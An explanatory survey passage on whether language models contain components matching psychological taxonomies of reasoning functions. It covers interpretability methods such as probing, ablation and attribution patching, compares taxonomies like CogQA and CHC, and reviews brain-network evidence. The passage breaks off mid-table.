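# Taxonomies of reasoning functions and whether language models contain matching components

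## What would it mean for reasoning to have parts inside a language model?

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Current models can solve problems that take a person several steps. Psychologists have long sorted these steps into kinds, such as remembering a fact, understanding a phrase, calculating, and deciding. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network when it produces an output, ask whether a model contains separate parts that correspond to those kinds.

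The CogQA dataset, from *Cognitive Mirrors* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), splits questions into steps and labels each step with one of eight cognitive functions. A cognitive function here is a kind of mental operation, defined by what it does rather than by what carries it out. For example, the question "What percent is 120 of 90?", which comes with five answer choices, has four steps. Recalling the formula (part divided by whole, times 100) is labeled knowledge recall. Recognizing that 120 is the part and 90 the whole is semantic understanding. Working out the answer, 133 1/3, is mathematical calculation, and matching it to option (A) is decision-making.

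The labels fit the steps well enough, but they may not name four separate things in the model. The fraction 120/90 reduces to 4/3, and a model whose training text often equated 4/3 with 133 1/3 percent could recall the number without dividing, even though the written step would still look like calculation. A single mechanism could also handle both the part-whole mapping and the division, so that the two steps would be separate only in the written solution. Ma and colleagues concede that a real step may draw on several functions at once and that one attention head may serve several functions. To tell whether the labels name four things in the model or describe one computation in four ways, researchers have to know what the model is made of and then interfere with it.

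### What there is to find in a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. At each position in the text, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which passes through a stack of layers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) treats this stream as a shared channel. It starts as a representation of the token, and each component then takes the stream's current contents as input and adds its output to the stream. Because the outputs add up, a component in layer 30 can use what a component in layer 3 added, even if no component in between used it.

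Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads move information from earlier positions to the current one. For example, a head might bring "90" forward to the position where the model has to give the answer. The feed-forward part of each layer works on one position at a time and contains many hidden units, or neurons. The models that Li and Subramani studied are small by current standards. They have between 234 and 1,188 components if we count heads and whole feed-forward blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 if we count individual neurons. So the size of "a part of the model" can vary by a factor of several hundred, depending on what we count.

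A subspace is a less tangible candidate for a part. The numbers at a position can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a subspace is a set of directions in that space (its rank is the number of independent directions). A single direction can involve every coordinate a little, so a cognitive function could occupy a well-defined subspace without being located in any particular head or neuron.

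Neurons are hard to interpret for a related reason. One neuron may respond to city names, date formats and programming-language tokens, an example from *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. In a toy example adapted from *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), a network with two neurons represents three colours, with red as (1, 0), blue as (0, 1) and purple as (1, 1). The first neuron responds to both red and purple. A purple detector that sums the two neurons outputs 2 for purple, but also 1 for red. Shi and colleagues call this cross-talk interference. It does little harm when features are sparse, meaning few are active on any one input, because most of the possible interference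 then never occurs.

Toy networks exhibit superposition, as *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) notes, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still classes it as a hypothesis in large models. A neuron that responds to several features doesn't prove superposition. Two features at (1, 1) and (1, −1) do not overlap, yet each of the two neurons responds to both. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating features relative to the neurons in this way is enough to make a neuron respond to several of them. Single-purpose and many-purpose neurons can also sit in the same layer, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026). This matters in the search for reasoning functions because, if arithmetic and date-reading turn out to use the same neurons, they may share a mechanism, or they may lie along separate directions that involve the same neurons.

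### Three meanings of "modular"

Researchers who find separate parts tend to call the model modular, and the word covers at least three ideas.

The least demanding sense of "part" is functional specialisation, where a component matters much more for one kind of task than for others. Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in Cognition*, argue that evolutionary psychologists meant only this by modularity, and that their critics attacked something else. A component can be specialised however it is connected to its neighbours.

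A system has near-decomposability, a term from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, if its parts interact strongly within groups and weakly between them, whether or not the groups have a purpose. His example was a building with good insulation between rooms and flimsy partitions between the cubicles inside each room. If the cubicles are heated unevenly, each room reaches a single temperature within hours, but the rooms still differ from one another for days. Over short periods, one can therefore study a room by itself.

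The philosopher Jerry Fodor set a much stricter standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), Fodor listed nine marks of a module, including speed, automatic operation and a restricted subject matter, and a system qualifies if it has most of them to an appreciable degree. The most important mark is informational encapsulation, which means that a module can use only its inputs and its own store of information while it works. The standard illustration is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length still look unequal after the viewer has measured them, because the visual system cannot use the measurement.

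Fodor thought perception and language were modular in this sense and reasoning was not. He argued that anything a person knows might bear on what they should believe next (botany may constrain astronomy, if someone finds the connection), and no encapsulated system could have access to all of it. Later theorists relaxed the definition of a module. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, who holds that the mind is modular throughout, no longer required modules to be encapsulated in Fodor's sense.

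Transformers seem unlikely to contain Fodor's modules, because every later component can read the residual stream. But a trained head's weights respond to some directions in the stream and ignore others, so a head could still be closed to most information in practice. Someone would have to measure this, and the usual experiments measure something else. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, for instance, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) base their case on how much the important neurons for different tasks overlap and on the effects of ablation, both of which measure specialisation. They leave the question of how much information passes between the groups of neurons to future work.

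A model could have one of these properties without the others. Some attention heads might matter only for percentages yet draw on everything in the residual stream, which would make them specialised but not encapsulated. Two groups of neurons might hardly interact while each did some arithmetic and some recall. The model would then be nearly decomposable, but into parts that match no function named in psychology.

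### Reading a component, and damaging it

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. Ma and colleagues trained theirs on the outputs of attention heads to predict which of the eight labels a step carries. If a probe does well on steps it was not trained on, the activations contain information that separates the labels, but the model may not use that information. Steps labelled as calculation are full of digits, so a probe might succeed by detecting digits in the output of a component that plays no part in the calculation. Barez and colleagues recount how probing studies from 2016 to 2019 catalogued many kinds of information in activations, and they urge care in drawing conclusions from the presence of information alone.

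To find out what the model uses, researchers have to interfere with it. Ablation removes or replaces a component's activity, and the choice of replacement matters. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 4.0 across many inputs. It is 4.6 on "What percent is 120 of 90?" and 3.9 on an altered question, "What percent is 120 of 80?" On the first question, zero ablation sets the activation to 0, mean ablation sets it to 4.0, and counterfactual ablation sets it to 3.9, the value from the altered question.

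Han and colleagues avoid zero ablation as their main method because zero lies outside the range of natural activations, so accuracy may fall for reasons unrelated to what the neuron does. Mean ablation keeps the neuron's usual contribution and removes what varies from one input to the next. Counterfactual ablation removes only what distinguishes the two questions, so a neuron that every division needs would look irrelevant if it took the same value for 90 and for 80. The choice of method has sometimes made little difference. Han and colleagues report similar results with all three replacements, and Li and Subramani, who mainly used zero ablation, reached the same conclusions with mean ablation.

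Removing almost any part of a network lowers its performance a little, so an ablation needs a control. Li and Subramani also ablate a random set of components, matched in number and type to the set they are testing, and compare the two drops in performance. If a model answers 90 percent of items correctly when intact, 80 percent after the random ablation and 35 percent after the targeted one, their necessity score is (80 − 35)/90, or 0.5.

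Running a model with a component's activity swapped in from another input goes by the name of activation patching. The method measures the effect directly, but it is slow, because the number of runs is the number of prompts times the number of components, as *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) sets out. With 1,000 prompts and 350,000 neurons that comes to 350 million runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects on a prompt together, using the gradient: how steeply the model's preference for the right answer changes as one nudges each activation. Han and colleagues score each neuron like this:

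attribution = (activation on original input − activation on altered input) × gradient

Some papers subtract the other way round, which only flips the sign. In the percentage example, changing 90 to 80 changes the right answer from 133 1/3 to 150, and the gradient refers to the model's preference for the first answer over the second. Here are three neurons with invented numbers:

| Neuron | Original ("of 90") | Altered ("of 80") | Gradient | Attribution |
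|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.6 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| B | 4.6 | 3.9 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| C | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0.8 | 0 |

Neuron A responds to the change of number, and the output depends on A. Neuron B responds just as much, but hardly anything downstream depends on it. Of the three, neuron C influences the output most, but it scores zero because its activation is the same for both questions.

The formula approximates the model's response with a straight line. If the preference for the right answer climbs steeply as the activation goes from 3.9 to 4.3 and is flat above that, the gradient at 4.6 is zero, and a neuron whose replacement would change the answer gets a score of zero. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two classes of failure that make the method miss components that matter. In a test on the small model GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*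 (2026) traces 80 percent of the method's error to four components. Han and colleagues therefore use attribution to pick candidate neurons, and then ablate them.

### Four strengths of claim

With these tools a study might support any of four claims about the calculating step, in rising order of ambition:

1. One can decode the function from the component.
2. The component is selectively necessary for the function.
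3. The component is sufficient for the function.
4. The same component serves new tasks of that kind in other formats.

Shi and colleagues similarly grade claims about individual features on a six-level scale, from presence in the representation to an explanation of the network's computation.

Decoding requires a probe that beats chance on unseen steps. The evidence is much more convincing if the probe still beats chance after the experimenter balances surface cues such as digits.

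Showing that a component is selectively necessary for a function requires ablating it and making two comparisons. Ablating the component must hurt the function more than ablating a matched random set does, and it must hurt other functions much less. Li and Subramani show why the second comparison matters. Across six tasks, they found sets of heads and feed-forward blocks that were clearly necessary for most tasks, but ablating a different task's set did about as much damage. With one method of choosing the sets, ablating a task's own set lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the other tasks' sets did. With another method, the difference was 5.4 points. Sets of individual neurons were far more selective but also unstable. The neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples covered only about 4 percent of a typical example's set. Whether a study finds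 specialized components can therefore depend on the size of the components it examines.

Even when damage impairs only one of two tasks, that task may just be the more fragile one. Neuropsychologists, who face the same problem with brain injuries, look for a double dissociation: damage to A impairs task 1 but not task 2, and damage to B does the reverse. A difference in fragility alone cannot easily produce both results. For the percentage question, ablating one set of heads would have to impair recall of the formula but not the division 120 ÷ 90, and ablating another set would have to impair the division but not the recall.

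A component can be necessary without being sufficient. The head that carries "90" forward is necessary for the division but does none of it. In the strong sense, components are sufficient if they reproduce the behaviour with the rest of the model disabled. A weaker test runs the model on the altered question, restores a component's activity from the original run, and checks whether the original answer returns. A positive result is easy to over-interpret. If activity from the "of 90" run changes the answer from 150 back to 133 1/3, the component may contain the quotient, or it may contain only the number 90, with the division done later.

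A different pair of questions can test whether the component holds the quotient or the whole. "What percent is 120 of 90?" and "What percent is 160 of 120?" both have the answer 133 1/3. Researchers can copy the component's activity from the run on 160 of 120 into the run on 120 of 90. If the component holds the quotient, the answer should still be 133 1/3. If it holds the whole, the model should divide 120 by 120 and answer 100.

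The claims are ordered more by ambition than by logic, since a component can also be sufficient without being necessary if another part of the model does the same job when that component fails.

The claim that a component also serves new tasks in other formats comes closest to saying that the model has a part for calculation. Testing it means finding the component on one task and damaging it on another. Han and colleagues built pairs of tasks for this, such as one that presents arithmetic problems in symbols ("132 - 129 =") and another that spells out the same kind of problem in English words. They pick neurons by their importance for a source task, then ablate them while the model works on a different target task. A neuron that contributes to subtraction should matter in both formats, whereas one that handles strings of digits should matter only for the symbols. Likewise, the component behind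 133 1/3 should matter for "120 / 90 =", for the same division in words and for a story problem that needs it, but should make little difference when the question asks only for the formula. The test requires deciding beforehand which tasks are of the same kind, and the published lists of reasoning functions do not all group tasks the same way.

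## Which lists of reasoning functions have been proposed?

Psychologists wrote some lists of reasoning functions to score people on tests or to simulate a person solving a problem, and programmers wrote others to find out what their systems got wrong. Few of the lists in use began as descriptions of a language model. What counts as one category depends a good deal on the list's purpose, so it helps to sort the lists by origin.

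### Lists from test scores

Suppose several hundred people take four tests of vocabulary, general facts, number series and picture puzzles. Scores on vocabulary and facts correlate at 0.7, as do scores on series and puzzles, and every other pair correlates at 0.4. Factor analysis, a statistical method for explaining many correlations with a few underlying quantities, would yield two factors, one for each closely related pair. Because the other correlations are also positive, a more general factor could explain why the two factors are correlated.

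In 1993 the psychologist John Carroll published an analysis of this kind covering more than 460 sets of scores. He sorted abilities into three levels, or strata, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities in the middle and narrow ones at the bottom. Kevin McGrew later merged Carroll's scheme with the work of Raymond Cattell and John Horn, who had separated fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) from acquired knowledge. The merged scheme is called the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises McGrew's version, which has 16 broad abilities and over 80 narrow ones. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, long-term storage and retrieval, smell, and touch. According to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), nearly all major IQ tests have adopted the CHC approach over the past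 three decades.

A CHC ability is a pattern in how people differ. If everyone were equally good at some skill, it would produce no correlations and therefore no factor, even if the brain had a dedicated mechanism for it. Two skills that people learn in the same classroom might correlate strongly even if the brain handles them differently. So even in people, a factor is only indirect evidence of a mechanism.

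In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) turned CHC into a scorecard for artificial general intelligence, which they define as matching the breadth and quality of a well-educated adult's thinking. They dropped the physical abilities and kept ten domains, each worth 10 percent. Deduction and induction belong to "on-the-spot reasoning". Arithmetic, including word problems, belongs to mathematical ability, and commonsense is part of general knowledge, along with science and history. They split long-term storage and retrieval, a single ability in McGrew's table, into two domains. Basic arithmetic also appears under speed, with 9 × 10 × 11 as a sample item.

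*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), another proposal for judging AI systems, also draws on CHC but keeps only five domains and gives half of the total score to sensorimotor ability. It also notes that psychologists continually reorganise CHC. The theory evidently does not determine how many categories a list for machines should have.

### Lists from theories of how people think

A different tradition starts with the process of solving a problem. Adele Diamond's 2013 review of executive functions, the abilities that keep behaviour directed at a goal, names three core ones: inhibition, working memory and cognitive flexibility. Reasoning, problem solving and planning build on these. Someone working out a sale price needs working memory to hold the original price, and may need inhibition to avoid giving the discount as the answer. Diamond's list excludes arithmetic and factual knowledge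 because it covers the control of thinking, not its content.

John Anderson's ACT-R is a theory of cognition detailed enough to run as a computer program. *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes it as five modules. Perception passes information to working memory, which fetches if-then rules from procedural memory to choose the next action. If a rule needs a fact, working memory gets it from declarative memory, and a motor module carries out the action. Arithmetic has no module of its own. A child who knows that 3 + 4 = 7 retrieves the fact from declarative memory, while a child who doesn't may count up from 3 using a series of rules from procedural memory.

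Dual-process theory divides thinking into only two kinds. One is fast and intuitive but prone to error, and the other is slow and deliberate. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) places it among the theories psychologists developed to explain why people sometimes reason well and sometimes badly. In most of the other lists, a single category can include both kinds of thinking. Arithmetic, for example, includes 3 + 4, which most adults answer instantly, and 38 × 47, which they have to work out.

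### Lists from logic and from benchmarks

Logicians classify inferences by how the conclusion relates to the premises. Charles Sanders Peirce illustrated his three kinds with a bag of beans:

- Deduction: all the beans in this bag are white, and these beans are from this bag, so these beans are white. If the premises are true, the conclusion must be.
- Induction: these beans are from this bag and they are white, so all the beans in the bag are white. A single black bean would refute it.
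- Abduction: all the beans in this bag are white, and these beans are white, so these beans are from this bag. The conclusion would explain the premises, but the beans may have come from somewhere else.

This classification does not specify how anyone reaches the conclusion. A student could get a deduction right by applying a rule, drawing a diagram or remembering the answer. Hendrycks and colleagues test deduction and induction but not abduction.

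In 2015 Jason Weston and colleagues at Facebook released bAbI, a set of 20 simple question-answering tasks based on short, artificially generated stories. Two of the tasks are named after concepts in logic (basic deduction and basic induction). Others are named after a subject, such as size or position, or after the form of the answer, such as yes/no questions and lists. Three more differ in whether the answer depends on one, two or three sentences of the story. The list therefore combines at least four principles of classification. This is fine for finding out where a program fails, which was bAbI's purpose, but it gives little reason to expect 20 corresponding mechanisms in a model.

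Researchers have since come to name skills after the datasets used to test them. A model that does well on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, is said to have "mathematical reasoning", and one that does well on CommonsenseQA is said to have "commonsense reasoning". Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat success on a dataset as necessary but not sufficient for having the ability. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, add that a score can mislead if the dataset doesn't isolate the ability it is supposed to measure, and they want each ability tested in several formats. Their team at Google DeepMind listed the abilities first, then launched a public competition to build the tests (Burnell and Kelly, 2026, *Measuring progress toward AGI*).

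### Lists made for language models

The eight functions of Ma and colleagues are the list that researchers have most directly tried to match to attention heads. They call the first four low-level and the rest high-order:

- Retrieval: locating information in the question or earlier text.
- Knowledge recall: accessing stored facts or procedures.
- Semantic understanding: interpreting words, phrases or concepts.
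- Syntactic understanding: analysing the grammar of a sentence.
- Mathematical calculation: carrying out arithmetic or other numerical operations.
- Logical reasoning: drawing conclusions from formal logical relationships.
- Inference: deriving information that the text leaves implicit.
- Decision-making: choosing the best of several alternatives.

Ma and colleagues credit Anderson and Diamond as inspiration, but the debt is loose. None of Diamond's three core functions appears in the list.

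To apply the labels, they took 150 questions from each of five existing datasets and had GPT-4o split every question into steps and label them. Three annotators then checked the steps and corrected the labels, which left 570 questions and 3,402 steps. The definitions in GPT-4o's instructions differ somewhat from those above. They define "inference" as following logical rules to deduce new statements from given information, and "logical reasoning" as drawing conclusions from premises by established rules of logic. These two are hard to tell apart reliably. The instructions also required every step to need only one skill, so the one-label-per-step structure was an assumption rather than a finding. The entry for knowledge recall links it to "the memory head", which brings a component into the definition before the search for components began, even though functions were supposed to be defined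 by what they do.

Zheng and colleagues proposed four stages of reasoning, in people or models, to organise other researchers' findings about attention heads. Knowledge recalling means retrieving relevant knowledge, and in-context identification means taking in the structure, grammar and meaning of the text at hand. Latent reasoning combines the two kinds of information to reach a conclusion, and expression preparation gets the result ready to be put into words. The order is not fixed, and a solver may go back and forth between stages. Besides ACT-R, the scheme draws on a model of problem solving in which people represent a problem as objects, attributes and relations. Arithmetic and logic both fall under latent reasoning, so even a perfect match to the four stages would not show whether a model separates the two.

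Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues (2024) divide language ability into formal and functional competence, guided by evidence that a network of brain regions handles language and little else. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) describe the two categories in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* Formal competence means getting the form of language right, and covers the sound patterns and structure of words, syntax, and word meaning. Functional competence means using language to achieve things in the world, and consists of formal reasoning (mathematics and logic), world knowledge (facts and commonsense), situation modelling (keeping track of a story or conversation) and social reasoning. Despite its name, formal reasoning is part of functional competence. Hanna and colleagues note that some researchers reject the separation altogether.

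Two newer lists are much broader. Li and colleagues collected 28 "cognitive elements" from the psychological literature and sorted them into four groups: properties that valid reasoning must keep, such as logical coherence; ways of monitoring and steering one's thinking, such as choosing a strategy; ways of organising knowledge, such as by cause, time or space; and operations such as checking a result or working backwards from a goal. They looked for these elements in 192,000 reasoning traces from 18 models and in 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud, and found nearly all of them in the models' traces. Finding a check in a model's trace doesn't establish that the model has a component for checking.

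The DeepMind list has ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others. Burnell and colleagues say they classify what a system can do, not how it does it, a distinction they take from the vision scientist David Marr. They therefore don't divide memory into short-term and long-term, since that division describes how the human brain works and may not apply to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues do separate working memory from long-term memory. Burnell and colleagues are not entirely consistent, because they say that automatic pattern matching would not typically count as reasoning, and applying that rule requires knowing how the system got its answer. They also expect AI systems to develop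 abilities that do not fit their list.

### The lists side by side

If a list has no entry for one of the four functions, the table gives the category whose definition seems to fit best, or "none" if no category fits.

| List and source | What it classifies | Number of categories | Retrieval | Logic | Arithmetic | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHC, McGrew's version | Abilities | 16 broad, over 80 narrow | Shares a broad ability with long-term storage | Fluid reasoning | Quantitative knowledge | Comprehension-knowledge |
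| Ten domains, Hendrycks and colleagues | Abilities | 10 | Own domain, from long-term memory only | On-the-spot reasoning | Mathematical ability, and again under speed | General knowledge |
| Executive functions, Diamond | Processes | 3 core, 3 built on them | None | Reasoning | None | None |
| ACT-R, Anderson | Processes | 5 | Declarative memory | Rules in procedural memory | Stored facts or rules | Declarative memory |
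| Dual-process theory | Processes | 2 | Either | Either | Either | Either |
| Kinds of inference, Peirce | Steps | 3 | None | The whole list | Deduction | None |
| bAbI, Weston and colleagues | Tasks | 20 | Finding one, two or three supporting facts | Basic deduction, basic induction | Counting | No task of that name |
| Eight functions, Ma and colleagues | Steps | 8 | From the text; recall from memory is separate | Logical reasoning, inference | Mathematical calculation | Mostly knowledge recall |
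| Four stages, Zheng and colleagues | Processes | 4 | Split between recalling and in-context identification | Latent reasoning | Latent reasoning | Knowledge recalling |
| Formal and functional competence, Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues | Abilities | 2, with 8 subdomains | None | Formal reasoning | Formal reasoning | World knowledge |
| Cognitive elements, Li and colleagues | Processes, and properties of reasoning | 28 in 4 groups | None | Logical coherence, among others | None | None |
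| Ten faculties, Burnell and colleagues | Abilities | 10 | Memory | Reasoning | No faculty of its own | Semantic memory |

Ma and colleagues use "retrieval" to mean finding something in the text, while Hendrycks and colleagues use it to mean getting something out of long-term memory, which Ma and colleagues call knowledge recall. Two papers could therefore both report a retrieval component but be referring to different functions.

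### One word problem under three lists

One problem in Ma and colleagues' CogQA dataset is to find the price of a newspaper subscription that normally costs $80, after a 45 percent discount. In the table below, the labels in the second column are the dataset's own. The other two columns follow from the definitions given by Zheng and colleagues and by Hendrycks and colleagues.

| Part of the solution | Ma and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues |
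|---|---|---|---|
| Find $80 and 45 percent in the question | Retrieval (two steps) | In-context identification | Arithmetic |
| Know how to take a percentage, and that a discount lowers the price | No step | Knowledge recalling | Arithmetic |
| 80 × 45/100 = 36 | Mathematical calculation | Latent reasoning | Arithmetic |
| 80 − 36 = 44 | Mathematical calculation | Latent reasoning | Arithmetic |
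| Put the answer into words | No step | Expression preparation | Arithmetic |

Hendrycks and colleagues classify tasks, and their definition of arithmetic includes word problems, so they give the whole problem one label. A researcher using their list to look for an arithmetic component would compare this problem with tasks from other domains, and could easily include attention heads that only copy "80" from the question.

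Ma and colleagues separate the copying from the calculating, but they have no step for knowing how percentages work. In the earlier question about what percent 120 is of 90, recalling the formula was a separate step, labeled knowledge recall. Here the same sort of knowledge is part of the step that produces $36. Whatever the model does to access it would therefore count as recall in one problem and as calculation in the other.

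The choice of list can reverse the meaning of a result. If one group of heads mattered both for subtracting 36 from 80 and for solving a logic puzzle about who knows whom, this would be a failure to separate calculation from logical reasoning under Ma and colleagues' list. It would be a success under the other two schemes made with language models in mind, because Zheng and colleagues put both tasks under latent reasoning, and Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues put both under formal reasoning.

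### Subject matter and operation

Some of these disagreements are about the boundaries between categories. "Commonsense" and "retrieval" differ in a more basic way, because commonsense is a subject matter (ordinary facts about how the world works), while retrieval is an operation that can be applied to information about any subject.

Hendrycks and colleagues give two sample questions for commonsense that require different operations. One asks what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete, which most people simply know. The other asks whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. Few people will have memorised that comparison, so they have to recall roughly how long each takes and then compare. The labels in CogQA also distinguish operations from subjects. Ma and colleagues drew on commonsense datasets, but commonsense is not among their eight functions. A multiple-choice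 question about what every person talks out of has two steps labelled knowledge recall and one labelled decision-making. Another question, from a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, asks whether a surfer who catches waves must be in the water. The step that supplies the everyday fact about surfing is also labelled knowledge recall.

Subject and operation can vary independently, as in this small grid:

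| | Everyday world | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | People talk with their mouths | 7 × 8 = 56 |
| Work out | A sandwich takes less time than a loaf of bread | 45 percent of 80 is 36 |

If a model had exactly one component for each of the four cells, a researcher whose list contains "retrieval" and "commonsense" would find two components for retrieval (the top row) and two for commonsense (the left column). The two sets would share one component out of three in total, so their Jaccard overlap (the number of shared items divided by the number of items in either set) would be 1/3. This overlap comes from the list, since every component is perfectly specialised, but the researcher might conclude that the model partly mixes the two functions.

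Other arrangements do not match labels to components much better. If the model had one component for retrieving and one for working things out, the first would match "retrieval" exactly, but commonsense questions would need both. A model with one component for the everyday world and one for numbers would have a match for "commonsense", but retrieval would be spread over both components. Each label would match only one component if the model had a retrieval component that wasn't used for commonsense questions and a commonsense component that did its own retrieval. Such a model is possible, but the definitions give no reason to expect it.

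Most of the lists mix the two principles. The ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues include general knowledge and mathematics alongside working memory, retrieval and speed. The list by Ma and colleagues is closer to a pure list of operations, though it includes mathematical calculation, which is tied to one subject. The mixture makes some sense for CHC, because people learn by subject. Someone who has had more mathematics lessons tends to do better at both algebra and geometry, whatever operations these involve, so the scores correlate. Something similar may happen in a language model, whose training text also tends to stick to one subject at a time, but this is a guess.

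Sorting by operation alone ignores the subject of the reasoning, which affects how well people perform the same operation. In Peter Wason's selection task, participants choose which cards to turn over to check an if-then rule. Li and colleagues recount that people often fail when the rule is abstract but succeed when a logically equivalent rule concerns a familiar social situation. An experiment on a language model therefore has to vary both operation and subject. It could pose the same deduction about letters and about drinking ages, and then ask for different operations on the same drinking ages. If a researcher compares only logic puzzles with commonsense questions, subject and operation change together, so no difference between the components can be traced to one or the other.

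## Does the human brain divide reasoning into separate systems?

Researchers who look for separate reasoning systems in language models often use the human brain as a template. Han and colleagues, for instance, sort their test tasks by which of four brain networks supports each kind of task in people. Most of the evidence for such networks comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of nearby neural activity, and some comes from patients with brain damage. There is strong evidence that language and reasoning are separate, but much weaker evidence for divisions within reasoning.

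### How a functional localizer works

The same functional area sits in a slightly different place in each person, so averaging many brains can produce overlaps that no single brain has. On a strip of cortex with ten positions, one person's positions 1 to 4 might respond to language and 5 to 8 to reasoning, while another person's positions 3 to 6 respond to language and 7 to 10 to reasoning. On a map averaged across the two, positions 5 and 6 respond to both, although neither person has a position that does.

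A functional localizer finds the area in each person separately. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2024), in *Deduction and Induction Dissociate*, outline the version that Evelina Fedorenko's group at MIT uses. For language it goes roughly like this:

1. The participant reads sentences and lists of made-up words in the scanner.
2. For each voxel (a small block of brain tissue), the researchers subtract the response to the made-up words from the response to the sentences. Both conditions involve looking at letters, so the difference should come mainly from word meaning and grammar.
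3. They keep the voxels with the largest differences, within zones where most people's language areas tend to fall.
4. They measure how those voxels respond to other tasks, and to a new batch of sentences and made-up words.

The new batch of data is necessary because some voxels will have scored highest by chance, and testing them on the data used to choose them would make the area look more selective than it is.

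How well a localizer works depends on its contrast. If one condition is harder as well as different in kind, the subtraction also picks up areas that respond to effort. The contrast doesn't show what else an area does. Voxels that respond more to sentences than to made-up words might respond to arithmetic as strongly as to sentences, and only the fourth step would show this.

### Four networks

Han and colleagues' template has four networks, each with its own localizer:

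| Network | Typical contrast | Where it lies |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Sentences against lists of made-up words | Left frontal and temporal lobes |
| Multiple Demand | Remembering eight squares in a grid against four | Frontal and parietal lobes on both sides |
| Theory of Mind | Stories about a false belief against stories about an out-of-date photograph | Includes the right temporoparietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet |
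| Intuitive physics | Judging which way a tower of blocks will fall against judging its colours | Frontal and parietal lobes |

Fedorenko's language network has the most evidence. *Evidence from formal logical reasoning* (Kean, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which the network responds during comprehension and production, and in many languages, but not during arithmetic, music or demanding memory tasks. It does not respond to computer code either, even though code has something like a grammar. *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks* (Gao, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) reports that the network still responds to sentences when the task changes.

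The neuroscientist John Duncan named the Multiple Demand network for its response to many kinds of difficult task, including arithmetic and code. Damage to the network is associated with lower fluid intelligence, which is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Because the network responds to such different tasks, it is evidence for a shared resource as much as for separate, specialised systems.

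Rebecca Saxe and Nancy Kanwisher described the Theory of Mind response in 2003. Their belief stories and photograph stories both require the reader to keep track of a representation that no longer matches the world, so the extra response to belief stories should be specific to minds. However, *The Role of the Right Language Network and the Multiple‐Demand Network* (2025) cites a pooled analysis in which maps for social inference and word meaning overlap in several areas. Social inference may depend on word meaning, or some of the texts in the language experiments may have been about people.

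The case for a separate physics network, which Jason Fischer and colleagues reported in 2016, is weaker. In *Distinct and shared neural resources* (2026), areas that responded more to moving objects than to social agents also responded more when participants had to remember many locations rather than few. People with a stronger response did better on the memory task, which suggests that these areas contributed to it. Earlier experiments had found that the areas carry information about stability and mass, and that they are more closely connected with one another than with the Multiple Demand network. They may therefore be specialised for physics only in the sense that they respond to it more than to other things.

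These four networks do not divide thinking by a single principle. The Theory of Mind and intuitive physics networks respond to particular subjects, while the Multiple Demand network responds to difficulty. *Parallel systems for social and spatial reasoning within the cortical apex* (Deen and Freiwald, 2022) reports another division by subject. Participants reasoned about and remembered familiar people, places and objects, and thinking about people used different areas of the frontal, parietal and temporal lobes than thinking about places. If the brain can use separate areas for similar operations on different subjects, a list of operations alone, such as "retrieval" and "inference", will not match its layout.

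### Logic without language

Logic is a hard test for the claim that language and thought are separate, because logic and language both build complex structures out of smaller parts, and many philosophers have held that people reason in words. Kean and colleagues tested the claim in 2026 with brain-damaged patients and fMRI.

The two patients, S.A. and G.S., had extensive damage to the language areas of the left hemisphere. They performed at or near chance on tests of grammar and had trouble working out who did what to whom in a sentence like "The diver splashed the dolphin". One reasoning task showed them how a list of numbers changed, such as [5, 7] into [7, 5, 7], and they had to discover the rule and apply it to new lists. S.A. solved 19 of 25 rules and G.S. solved 39 of 40, and neither result differed significantly from those of 40 healthy people of similar age. Their scores on a standard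 test of completing visual patterns, 25 and 26 out of 30, were about two standard deviations above the average for their age. Other patients with aphasia (loss of language through brain damage) can still calculate, reason about causes and work out what someone else believes.

Two patients are enough to show that adults can do this kind of reasoning without an intact language system. They cannot show that healthy people normally do, which is where the scanner comes in. Twenty-nine adults took the language and Multiple Demand localizers. Seventeen of them did the number-rule task and a pattern task, and 23 judged syllogisms. An easy syllogism had the form "If the lamp is on, the room is warm; the lamp is on; so the room is warm" (modus ponens). A hard one ran backwards: "the room is not warm; so the lamp is not on" (modus tollens). The language areas responded as follows, in percent change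 from a resting baseline:

| Task | Control condition | Change in the demanding condition |
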